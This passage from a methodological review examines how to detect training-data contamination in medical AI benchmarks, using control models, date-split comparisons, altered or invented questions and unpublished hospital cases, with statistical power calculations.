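Hiding a wrong choice may be a better probe, because a wrong choice is harder to infer from medical knowledge. In an earlier experiment that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, GPT-4 reproduced the hidden choice exactly for 57% of MMLU questions. Some wrong choices are still easy to guess, so this probe also needs a comparison with new questions.

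### An old model as a control

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) show why controls matter in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*. They used four methods to check open models that can read images for contamination from SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, three public sets of questions about medical images. As a control, they included BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions.

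Two of the methods compare models with each other. The first flags questions that are much more predictable to one model than to the others. On SLAKE, it flagged about 24% of the questions for both CheXagent, a model for reading chest X-rays, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general model. The second compares lists of the 25 questions most predictable to each model, and the lists for these two models were identical. In an earlier draft, Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that both had trained on the same medical data.

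BLIP-2 gave almost the same results. The first method flagged about 20% of the SLAKE questions for all three models, and BLIP-2's list of 25 questions was identical to the other two models' lists. Xu and colleagues therefore withdrew their interpretation and advise against relying on either method without a control.

The other two models in the group had unusually low scores across all of SLAKE, which made any model with normal scores look suspicious, especially on questions with only a few possible answers, such as yes or no. Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation without contamination, where the method flagged 30.7% of the questions for a clean model.

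The third method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. If the model never trained on the benchmark file, the published order should have no advantage. Researchers shuffle the questions thousands of times, and the p-value is roughly the share of shuffled orders that the model rates at least as probable as the published one. A low p-value suggests that the model was trained on the file. This method cannot detect exposure to source articles, because the articles do not appear in the benchmark's order.

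LLaVA-OneVision seemed to prefer the published order of PathVQA (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016). Xu and colleagues attribute both results to PathVQA's grouping of questions by source slide. Qwen2.5-VL, another general model, preferred the published order of SLAKE (p = 0.0005), and BLIP-2 did not. Xu and colleagues consider the SLAKE result the strongest sign of memorization in the three main benchmarks.

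The clearest results came from a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA. Five models, including the medical model MedGemma, tended to score its published order above shuffled ones, while BLIP-2 had a p-value of 1.000. Xu and colleagues recommend treating this copy as contaminated. However, a p-value of 1.000 means nearly every shuffled order scored at least as high as the published one. If order did not affect BLIP-2's scores, a p-value this high would be about as unlikely as one near zero.

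It may also not be clear what the test measured. Xu and colleagues write that they can repeat the shuffles using one saved score per question, without rerunning the model. If so, the test detects patterns in the scores along the list, not whether a model learned the questions in order. Sorting a file by topic could create such patterns, which could raise the p-value for one model and lower it for another. The results for OmniMedVQA and SLAKE are therefore weaker evidence of contamination than they first appear.

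For the fourth method, Xu and colleagues used two image-comparison tools to search 1.85 million figures from PMC articles for close matches to the test images. The search flagged 20 images from SLAKE. The researchers checked all 20 and found that 19 matched the same kind of scan from a different patient. The other might have been a true duplicate. The models had no consistent advantage on questions about the flagged images.

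### The dispute over OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, has cited contamination to dispute an unfavourable comparison. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better on 1,000 test items. *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in 2026.

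OpenEvidence replied on LinkedIn that other models "have seen the questions–and answers!", in a post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*. The company also objected to HealthBench, an OpenAI test, partly because OpenEvidence had lost marks for leaving out an email header. Spichak (2026) reported for JMIR, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that the company asked the journal to retract the paper and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest.

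OpenEvidence has an interest in discrediting a study in which its product did worse. Kucharski notes that in 2025 the company announced that its AI was the first to score 100% on the US licensing examination. Doubts about public exam questions would apply to that score too.

The complaint is still plausible. The study used questions from MedQA, which have been public for years, and the general models probably trained on some of them. According to JMIR, the paper's peer reviewers were also concerned that training exposure would make the three AI models that graded the answers favour the general models.

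But contamination can explain the result only if it helped the general models more than it helped OpenEvidence. Typing benchmark questions into rival models cannot establish this. The company would need to run the same test on its own product, and to try the same prompts with new questions to see whether the models also appear to recognize those. Xu and colleagues warn that claims of contamination based on a single unvalidated method can unfairly discredit legitimate benchmarks and models.

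Nananukul and Kejriwal's results also give some reason to doubt that memorized questions made a large difference. Naming the benchmark did not help models complete its questions, and average accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the questions the models could not reconstruct. However, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested different models from those in the disputed study, and their probes could have missed some memorization.

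After reviewers criticized the original tests, Vishwanath and colleagues added a custom test called RCQ. If its questions were new, the models could not have memorized the answers, so the RCQ results would test OpenEvidence's complaint better than the MedQA results.

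## Accuracy on cases published before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorized an article published after its training cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. In a date-split comparison, researchers divide cases from one series at that date and compare the model's accuracy on the older and newer cases. If the model recalled some of the older cases, it should do worse on the newer ones, which it can answer only from general medical knowledge.

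The main advantage of a date split is that researchers do not need to know what form the exposure took. It should detect reworded questions, which an overlap search misses, and cases where the model remembers the diagnosis but not the wording, which a completion probe misses. It should also detect anything learned from press releases, reviews or translations. The size of the drop also estimates how much contamination inflates the score. If a model would solve 70% of cases without recall and recalls the answers to one in five older cases, the expected drop is six points, so a useful study must be able to detect a gap of about that size.

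### What the comparison assumes

Researchers need to know a model's training cutoff to divide cases into older and newer groups, but developers do not always disclose it. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a test built from questions on medical forums, used a model's release date when the cutoff was unknown. Models are usually released months after their cutoff, so some cases in the older group were new to the model. If a stated cutoff is earlier than the true one, cases the model may have memorized can end up in the newer group. Both errors make the two groups more alike, so they can hide contamination but are unlikely to create a false sign of it.

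The cases from before and after the cutoff also have to be equally hard, and difficulty can change from year to year. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) plots the accuracy of several models on Iranian medical examinations from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy dipped on the 2020 and 2021 exams, well before the cutoffs of the leading models. The researchers suggest that examiners set harder questions during the pandemic because students had more time to study. Whatever the reason, comparing exams from before and after the end of 2019 would have shown a drop unrelated to training data. Accuracy on the 2023 and 2024 exams, which came after most of the models' cutoffs, was similar to earlier years.

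A third assumption is that no version of a newer case was public before the cutoff. Doctors sometimes post a preprint or present a patient at a conference long before the journal article appears. A model could then recall a case that counts as new, which would again hide a drop in accuracy. For the same reason, the model must not be able to look the case up during the test. The diagnostic system that Buckley and colleagues tested on CPC-Bench searches a database of 1.6 million abstracts, so they had to exclude each case's own entry.

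Outdated knowledge can also lower a model's accuracy on cases published after its training cutoff. For example, researchers have used an NEJM case of a patient with Covid-19 pneumonia. A model whose training data ended in 2019 would miss that diagnosis however well it reasoned, and it would also get questions wrong if treatment guidelines had changed. Contamination would also make accuracy lower after the cutoff than before it, so a simple before-and-after comparison is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

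A model's exposure to articles probably declines gradually before the training cutoff, because an article published a month before it has had little time to be cited and copied. When Buckley and colleagues asked models to name the source of a medical claim, accuracy declined for sources published after 2020, even though one of the models, OpenAI's o3, had a cutoff of 31 May 2024. If models also memorize recent case reports less well, a study that takes its older cases from the last year or two before the cutoff will underestimate the effect of contamination on a benchmark of well-known cases from 2010.

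### Little or no drop on NEJM cases

*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, on 70 CPCs that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4. Because Llama's pretraining had ended in December 2023, the study added 22 CPCs published between January and July 2024. The model could not search the internet, and two physicians graded its lists of possible diagnoses. The lists included the right diagnosis in 49 of the 70 older cases (70%) and 16 of the 22 newer ones (73%). The right diagnosis came first in 41% of the older cases and 45% of the newer ones.

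In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 CPCs. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones (p = 0.59). These percentages fit 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones, and a chi-squared test on those counts with the usual small-sample correction gives the same p-value. Accuracy was about six points lower on the newer cases, but chance could easily produce that difference in samples this small. *Science* published what seems to be the journal version in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the research also included patients from a Boston emergency department.

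SDBench provides a larger comparison. It gives a system a short summary of an NEJM case, and the system has to ask for further findings. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) set aside the 56 most recent of their 304 cases, from 2024 and 2025, and used the other 248 while developing Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. MAI-DxO performed comparably on the older and recent cases, even though its designers could have unintentionally tuned it to the older ones. Nori and colleagues conclude that memorization did not drive its results.

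The evidence is weaker for some models than for others because Nori and colleagues split the cases at one date, although the models had different cutoffs. A figure caption describes the recent cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the text claims this only for most of them. That is plausible for o3. If the 56 cases were spread evenly from January 2024 to May 2025, about 40 came out after its cutoff. However, Nori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Yan and colleagues list cutoffs of January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and March 2025 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so most of the recent cases were probably public before these cutoffs.

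The recent cases may also have been easier, which would hide a drop in the models' accuracy. Nori and colleagues gave 21 physicians only the recent cases, on which their accuracy was 19.9%, so there is no physician score on the older cases for comparison. The AMIE study by McDuff and colleagues provides some evidence that the recent cases were not easier, because unassisted physicians did about equally well on what seem to be the newest CPCs and on the whole collection.

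Buckley and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with CPC-Bench. They found similar performance on newer cases and conclude that this reduces concerns about leakage. Their 377 diagnostic cases run from January 2015 to February 2025. If the cases were published at an even rate, about 28 appeared after o3's cutoff. By the cutoffs that Yan and colleagues list, only about three appeared after Gemini 2.5 Pro's and none after Claude 4 Sonnet's. The comparison is therefore informative for o3 at best, and the sample of newer cases is small even for that model.

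*Science* published Microsoft's newer results in October 2026, under the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Park (2026) reported in a Korean news article headlined "Better than doctors" that MAI-DxO solved 83% of 304 NEJM cases, while physicians solved 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. Splitting the results by date could provide evidence for or against memorization, which the overall figure does not. Suppose the set again contained 56 recent cases, and memorization had raised MAI-DxO's overall score from 70% to 83%. The system would then have solved about 86% of the older cases and 70% of the recent ones, a gap probably large enough for the split to reveal.

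### How large a drop these studies could miss

With *n*₁ older cases, *n*₂ newer cases and an overall accuracy of *p*, the standard error of the accuracy gap between the two groups is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)). A gap larger than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But a study would detect a true gap of exactly that size only about half the time, because chance makes the observed gap smaller as often as larger. For a study to detect a gap 80% of the time, the usual standard, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors.

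| Comparison | Older cases | Newer cases | Assumed accuracy | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 | 22 | 70% | 22 points | 31 points |
| o1-preview | 109 | 34 | 78% | 16 points | 23 points |
| SDBench | 248 | 56 | 80% | 12 points | 17 points |
| o3 on CPC-Bench (estimated counts) | 349 | 28 | 75% | 17 points | 24 points |

None of these comparisons could reliably detect a drop of six points, or even of ten. In the Llama study, each newer case changes accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 19 points to a gain of 24. For o1-preview, it runs from a drop of 23 points to a gain of 10. Averaging the two results, weighted by precision, gives a drop of about 3 points, with an interval from a drop of 16 to a gain of 10. This average treats the studies as independent, although they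 probably share some cases. These papers' findings of "no significant difference" therefore show only that a very large effect is unlikely.

Running the same cases more often averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it does not change which cases happened to fall on each side of a cutoff. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 NEJM cases, with 20 runs each. This produced more than 25,000 answers for each condition, but from only 61 cases. In their main analysis, they allow for differences between cases with a statistical model that gives each case its own level of difficulty.

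The *NEJM* also publishes too few CPCs for a precise test. CPC-Bench has 377 diagnostic cases, or about 37 a year. Even with unlimited cases from before the cutoff, researchers would need about 150 from after it, or about four years of cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in accuracy. Detecting a five-point drop would take nearly 600, or about 16 years of cases.

### A drop on open-access case reports

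Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, found that language models solved fewer cases published after their training cutoff. The cases came from reports in PMC's Open Access subset, which many training corpora draw on. For a pilot study, they randomly sampled reports from each half-year from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, and used language models to turn them into 200 question sets per half-year. Each set follows a patient from the first examination to later treatment, usually in three to six multiple-choice questions, and a model solves the case only if it answers every question correctly. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of cases from the period its training data covered, but nearly ten percentage points fewer of those published after its cutoff. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for the other models and attribute it to both contamination and outdated knowledge.

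A ten-point gap between two sets of 200 is about two standard errors, which is just significant (p ≈ 0.04). However, the 45.0% is GPT-5's best result, and the best of several results is likely to be partly due to luck. If nothing had changed over time, the chance that at least one of four earlier sets would beat the last one by ten points is roughly 8%. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same questions, so every model's score would fall if the 2025 reports happened to be harder.

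The scoring rule also magnifies the drop. The finished LiveClin benchmark averages 4.7 questions per case. If the pilot had a similar number and errors were independent, solving 45% of cases requires about 84% accuracy on individual questions, and solving 35.5% requires about 80%. The drop of nearly ten points in cases solved would then correspond to a drop of only about four points in accuracy on individual questions.

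To save money, Wang and colleagues did not have physicians review the pilot's questions, as they did for the finished benchmark. This probably matters little, because physicians' screening reduced the finished benchmark's pool only from 1,869 question sets to 1,822, and flawed questions would have to be more common in recent cases to cause a drop. GPT-5 also scored 35.5% on the finished benchmark, which uses reports from the first half of 2025. That is close to its score on the pilot's questions from after its cutoff, so flawed questions do not seem to have lowered the later score. The comparison is imperfect because the finished benchmark balances its cases across groups of diseases and the pilot did not.

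Differences in the mix of cases are harder to rule out. The models did much better in some specialties than in others, and a random sample of 200 reports from one half-year can contain more cancer cases than a sample from another. Rare diseases are a less likely explanation, because most models' accuracy on rare and common diseases differed by less than five points, and GPT-5 did better on the rare ones.

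Later monthly tests are a doubtful guide to how much case difficulty normally varies. All nine models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on cases from July 2025 than on those from the first half of the year, and their scores then fell by 2.5 to 2.8 points in August. A change in difficulty would explain why the scores moved together, but would not easily explain why a model scoring 9% and one scoring 36% moved by almost the same amount.

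### A smaller drop on questions from forums

LiveMedBench is a useful contrast because its 2,756 cases usually have no corresponding journal article. They come from online medical communities, where physicians answer questions from patients and colleagues. A model could have trained on the discussions themselves, but most of them have probably been copied and retold less often than a published case. Yan and colleagues turned the physicians' answers into scoring criteria and used another model to check which criteria each response met.

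Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set. Kimi K2 fell the most, by 3.99 points. Yan and colleagues say the lower scores confirm "pervasive data contamination risks", but they also mention outdated knowledge as a cause. The 32 models answered many of the same questions, so their results are not independent pieces of evidence.

These figures understate the gap in accuracy between older and newer cases, because the full set includes the newer ones. The reported fall equals the true gap multiplied by the share of cases from before the cutoff. That share depends on each model's cutoff, so comparing the reported falls of different models is misleading. If cases were spread evenly from January 2023 to January 2026, about 84% would predate Kimi K2's listed cutoff of July 2025, and its true gap would be about 4.8 points. About 27% would predate GPT-4o's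 cutoff of October 2023, so its reported fall would be about a quarter of the true gap.

Yan and colleagues also tested six models on cases from January 2026 alone, with and without a tool that retrieved medical reference material.

| Model | Full set | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23% | 36.84% | 37.17% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28% | 24.21% | 27.39% |
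| Baichuan M3 | 25.61% | 24.54% | 25.21% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.03% | 23.24% | 24.18% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.46% | 16.19% | 20.45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45% | 8.68% | 15.47% |

Contamination cannot explain all of this decline. Yan and colleagues list GLM-4.5 as released in August 2025, so it had not trained on any of the cases posted after that. No model's score fell by more than 3.99 points on all of those later cases together, but GLM-4.5's fell by 6.27 points on the January cases alone. Both groups of cases were new to the model, so the further decline must have come from something else, such as harder cases, more recent medical knowledge or chance. The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-14B, whose score fell by 6.77 points.

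Retrieval reversed all of Qwen3-14B's drop in score and more than half of the drop for four other models, but only about a seventh of GPT-5.2's. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability. But they do not report the effect of retrieval on older cases. If it raised those scores just as much, the recovery would not be evidence that the models' knowledge was out of date. Their analysis of the worst answers also fits poorly with this explanation. For the leading models, gaps in knowledge accounted for few errors, while 35% to 48% came from failure to consider the patient's circumstances.

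### Why the results seem to conflict

The simplest explanation is that these results do not conflict. The two NEJM studies with published figures give a combined estimate of about a 3-point drop, and LiveClin gives one of nearly 10 points. The difference is well within the margin of error, even before allowing for the selection of GPT-5's best half-year. SDBench is harder to reconcile with a ten-point drop because its systems tended to do better on recent cases, but it could still have missed a drop of that size.

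If the difference is real, access to the articles might explain it. Open-access reports are in many training corpora, often in several copies, while *NEJM* articles are behind a paywall, so models would be expected to recall more of LiveClin's older cases than of the *NEJM*'s. But Google's search found passages from about a fifth of the older CPCs in one training corpus, and well-known CPCs are probably retold more widely than an ordinary case report. If access does matter, stable scores on *NEJM* cases are not evidence that contamination has little effect on benchmarks such as CUPCase, whose questions come from open-access reports.

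Outdated knowledge seems at least as likely as contamination to explain the drop in accuracy on LiveClin. The NEJM tests are mostly about diagnosis, and the signs of most diseases do not change within a year or two. LiveClin also has questions about which test to order and which treatment to give, where recommendations change faster. Its designers labelled each question by clinical stage, so they could check whether the drop was larger for treatment questions. If it was just as large for diagnosis questions, outdated knowledge would be a weaker explanation.

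Uncertain cutoffs probably don't explain the drop in accuracy on LiveClin, because wrong dates tend to make the gap between older and newer cases look smaller. But they could have helped to hide a gap in SDBench and CPC-Bench, where some of the models' cutoffs were later than many or all of the "new" cases.

A drop in scores after the training cutoff may not be evidence that models memorized journal articles. Scores also fell on the forum material, most of which has no source article. They fell less than in LiveClin, but the two tests score answers so differently that the sizes of the drops are hard to compare.

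### A design that could separate the explanations

The best approach would be to test models with different cutoffs on the same cases. Suppose model A's training data ended in December 2023 and model B's in December 2024. On cases published in 2024, which only B could have trained on, A solves 60% and B solves 72%. On cases from 2025, which are new to both, A solves 58% and B solves 65%. B's lead is 12 points on the 2024 cases and 7 points on the 2025 cases. The 5-point difference is an estimate of what B gained from text published in 2024. A difference in difficulty between the two years would not normally produce this pattern, because both models answer the same questions.

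Some of the 5 points could still come from general medical news, such as a new drug covered in B's training data but not A's. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving both models the same up-to-date guidelines and reviews, leaving out the source article and anything that cites it. Unlike in LiveMedBench, they would do this for both older and newer cases. If B's extra advantage remained, memory of the articles would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also compare open-access and paywalled reports from the same months. General medical knowledge would be equally current for both, so a larger effect for open-access reports would suggest exposure to the articles during training.

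Wang and colleagues tested several models on reports from the same five half-years, so they could run a first version of this analysis with their existing scores. Accuracy should fall at each model's own cutoff if contamination caused the drop, but at the same point for all models if the newest reports were harder.

A precise answer would take far more cases. If one model succeeds where the other fails on about a quarter of cases, researchers would need roughly 1,600 cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra advantage of five points. They could find that many in PMC but not in the *NEJM*. Wang and colleagues selected 2,150 reports from a single half-year and spent about $2.44 per report on writing and screening questions with language models. At that price, questions for both periods would cost less than $8,000, not counting any review by physicians.

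## Tests with altered, invented and unpublished cases

A date split needs hundreds of recent cases. Researchers who don't have them can alter the questions in an existing benchmark so that remembering the original no longer helps, and check whether accuracy drops. They can also write questions about something that no text describes, or use unpublished patient cases.

A test could keep the piano tuner's age, job and hoarse voice but give him a normal chest scan and a recent thyroid operation. The most likely cause would then be damage to the nerve during surgery. A model that still answers "aneurysm" has probably recalled the article. A model that answers "lung tumour" is also wrong, but recall of the article would not explain its mistake. Most studies report only how far accuracy fell, which does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. Accuracy may also fall because the altered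 questions are harder or more oddly worded than the originals, or because they lack clues that had helped models guess.

### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

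| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text assigns the three middle drops differently among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so it is uncertain which drop belongs to which model. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals all fit a set of 74 questions and none fits a set of 68, so the intervals may come from an earlier version of the test set.

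Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. They interpret the drops in performance as a sign of pattern matching, which is broader than memorization. The drops are poor evidence of memorization in particular, because a model that had memorized "Reassurance" as the answer would choose the new option when "Reassurance" was missing, just as a model that had worked out the answer would. The change disrupts only weaker kinds of memory, such as familiarity with one of the choices or an association between the question and the letter C.

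The altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original questions by finding the best choice, but to pick "None of the other answers" it has to rule out all the others, which are not always clearly wrong. The clinician did not accept the new option in 32 of the 100 questions, presumably often because another choice was defensible. A model that always takes the most plausible choice would do well on the originals and badly on the altered questions, even if its training data contained none of them.

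The pattern across models fits this explanation better than it fits memorization. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest points, although such training would not remove MedQA from a model's memory. GPT-4o lost at least 26 points, even though the repeated-answer probe on MedThink-Bench had flagged only two of 500 questions for that model.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may handle this change better. But Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices and found that some newer models still depend heavily on them.

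The experiment would be much more informative with a control in which researchers wrote new questions in the style of MedQA and made the same substitution. If accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on MedQA and 28 on the new questions, memory of MedQA could explain at most a small part of the drop.

### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions meant to be answered using them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *NEJM*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*. High accuracy without the image is not suspicious in itself, because the text may describe the patient well enough to answer the question. Clinicians who profiled the benchmarks for the study judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be solved from the text.

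The researchers therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and offer five choices, so guessing would score 20%. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which was sensible. Its low score is therefore not evidence that it had memorized less.

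If recall explained all of GPT-5's advantage over guessing, the model would have recalled the answers to about 22% of these questions, since 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.20 is roughly 0.377. With the images, it scored 66.3%. Recall on that scale would account for nearly 10 percentage points of that score if the recalled questions were otherwise no easier or harder than the rest.

However, Gu and colleagues list several other possible explanations, including clues in the answer choices and a preference for common diagnoses. They tried to narrow these down by changing the choices while still withholding the image. They shuffled the choices in one version, and in others they replaced one to four of the wrong choices with choices from unrelated questions.

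| Model, without the image | Original choices | Shuffled | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced | All four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 29.7% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 36.6% | 32.6% | 24.6% | 17.1% |

Shuffling the answer options should lower the score of a model that has memorized the position of the right answer. Without the images, shuffling lowered three of the models' scores by four to six points and did not lower o4-mini's. With 175 questions, a six-point change is about ten answers. When the models were given the images, shuffling raised the same three models' scores by two to five points, which Gu and colleagues think may be chance. The losses without images could also be chance.

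Replacing the wrong choices had a much clearer effect. When all four came from other questions, every model in the table scored at chance level, although the right answer was still on the list. The models therefore needed the original wrong choices to identify the right answer and could not recognize it on its own, for instance as a disease that is often the answer in *NEJM* quizzes.

Memorization could explain this result, because when hundreds of questions have the same wording, only the set of choices identifies a particular one. But the wrong choices could also hint at the answer. People usually write each one to resemble the right choice in a different respect, so the right choice tends to have the most in common with the others. A model could use this pattern to answer a question that was not in its training data, and replacing the wrong choices would remove the clue.

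With the images restored, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model given the image can easily rule out unrelated choices.

Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 *NEJM* questions with one that matched a wrong answer choice, making that choice correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

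A model that had memorized the original question would tend to keep giving the old answer, so these drops are better evidence of memorization than those in the other tests. But the text still described the original patient, and any detail that favoured the old diagnosis would mislead a model that read carefully, even one that had not memorized the question. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The proportion of wrong answers that matched the original answer would be better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because errors caused only by harder images should be spread over the other choices as well.

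### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, measured how well models answer questions about material they could not have memorized. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. Two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote four-choice questions from its own textbook. The same models translated the resulting 488 questions into French.

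Twelve general models and two medical ones answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions scored 27% each and said they had mostly guessed, but they rated the questions as comparable in quality to licensing exam questions.

To find out where the models' advantage came from, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer choices. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it also had the questions. About half of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the choices alone. The choices it picked did not differ significantly in length from the others, so it was not simply picking longer answers.

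The model's written reasoning shows some of its tactics. In one case it favoured an answer, reasoning that very specific answers are often correct when the others are generic. In another it picked the choice that looked most like one an examiner would write. It also made up facts about the Glianorex, which mostly led it to wrong answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed its accuracy (70.3%).

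Some of its guesses were closer to medical reasoning. The model treated "autoimmune Glianorexiditis" as if it would behave like real autoimmune diseases. A good doctor might do the same with an unfamiliar disease, so not every point above 25% reflects a fault in the test.

Practice with exam questions seems to help even when it teaches nothing about the subject tested. Two medical versions of Mistral-7B, both trained on multiple-choice questions, beat the original model on English questions about the fictional Glianorex, which their training cannot have covered. They did not beat it in French, and Griot and colleagues suggest this was because the extra training lacked material in other languages. Across models, scores on the English questions also rose with scores on MedQA (R² = 0.60). This would be expected if some of the same skills helped on both tests, but more capable models would probably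 do better on both anyway.

The results make memorization less necessary to explain Gu and colleagues' findings. When DeepSeek-V3 saw only the answer choices to questions about an imaginary organ, it scored 29% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. GPT-5 scored 22% of the way on the *NEJM* questions without images. Clues in the choices could account for all of GPT-5's gain over guessing if the *NEJM*'s editors leave as many clues as a language model does.

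Human question writers may well leave fewer clues to the right answer. A language model that writes a question from a textbook tends to build the right answer from the textbook's phrases and has to make up the wrong ones, and another language model may be good at noticing the difference. Griot and colleagues used two question writers so that the result would not depend on one, but both were language models. They recommend repeating the test with real clinical knowledge published after the models' training cutoffs.

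If real exams did contain as many clues, high scores would greatly overstate what models know. A model that correctly answered 64% of the questions it knew nothing about could score 90% overall while knowing the answers to only 72% of the questions. Contamination would not cause this inflation, and a date-split comparison would not detect it, because old and new questions in the same format would contain the same clues.

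A paper about an invented organ can also end up in training data, and the organ is then no longer new to the model. Griot and colleagues' paper on their invented organ, the Glianorex, includes example questions, which may be in the training data of later models.

### Brain scans from one hospital

Tests on unpublished patients avoid the problem of changing the question. The model has no answers to recall, so its score measures its accuracy on new cases, which is the figure that matters to a hospital. Good accuracy on these cases shows that the model can diagnose patients it has not read about, but not that recall added little to its score on a published benchmark. To estimate how much recall added, researchers need published and unpublished cases of the same difficulty.

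The Eurorad study, *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, attempted such a comparison with 1,933 published radiology reports and 60 brain MRI cases from the non-public records of the researchers' own hospital. For each case, a model read a short history and a description of the images and suggested diagnoses. The answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was among the first three. The models saw no answer choices, so they did not have the clues that helped with the Glianorex.

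| Model | Eurorad, 1,933 cases | Hospital, 60 cases | Difference (points), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 76.7% | −2.9 (−18 to +12) |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.2% | 71.7% | −1.5 (−14 to +11) |
| Llama-2-70B | 47.8% | 31.7% | −16.1 (−29 to −3) |

The intervals in the last column combine the paper's margins of error for the two sets. For the two best models, the results are compatible with no inflation and with inflation of more than ten points. Llama-2-70B's drop is larger than chance would easily produce in a single comparison, but it was one of the largest among 16 models, some of which would show a sizeable drop by chance. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, because Llama 2 is older than the other two models and was trained on less text, so it had probably seen fewer of the reports.

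The two sets differ in subject matter as well as publication. Eurorad covers all of radiology, and only 413 of its cases are neuroradiology. Comparing those 413 with the hospital cases would be fairer. Two radiologists scored 75.0% and 83.3% on the hospital cases, but no radiologist read the Eurorad cases, so it is not known which set is harder for people.

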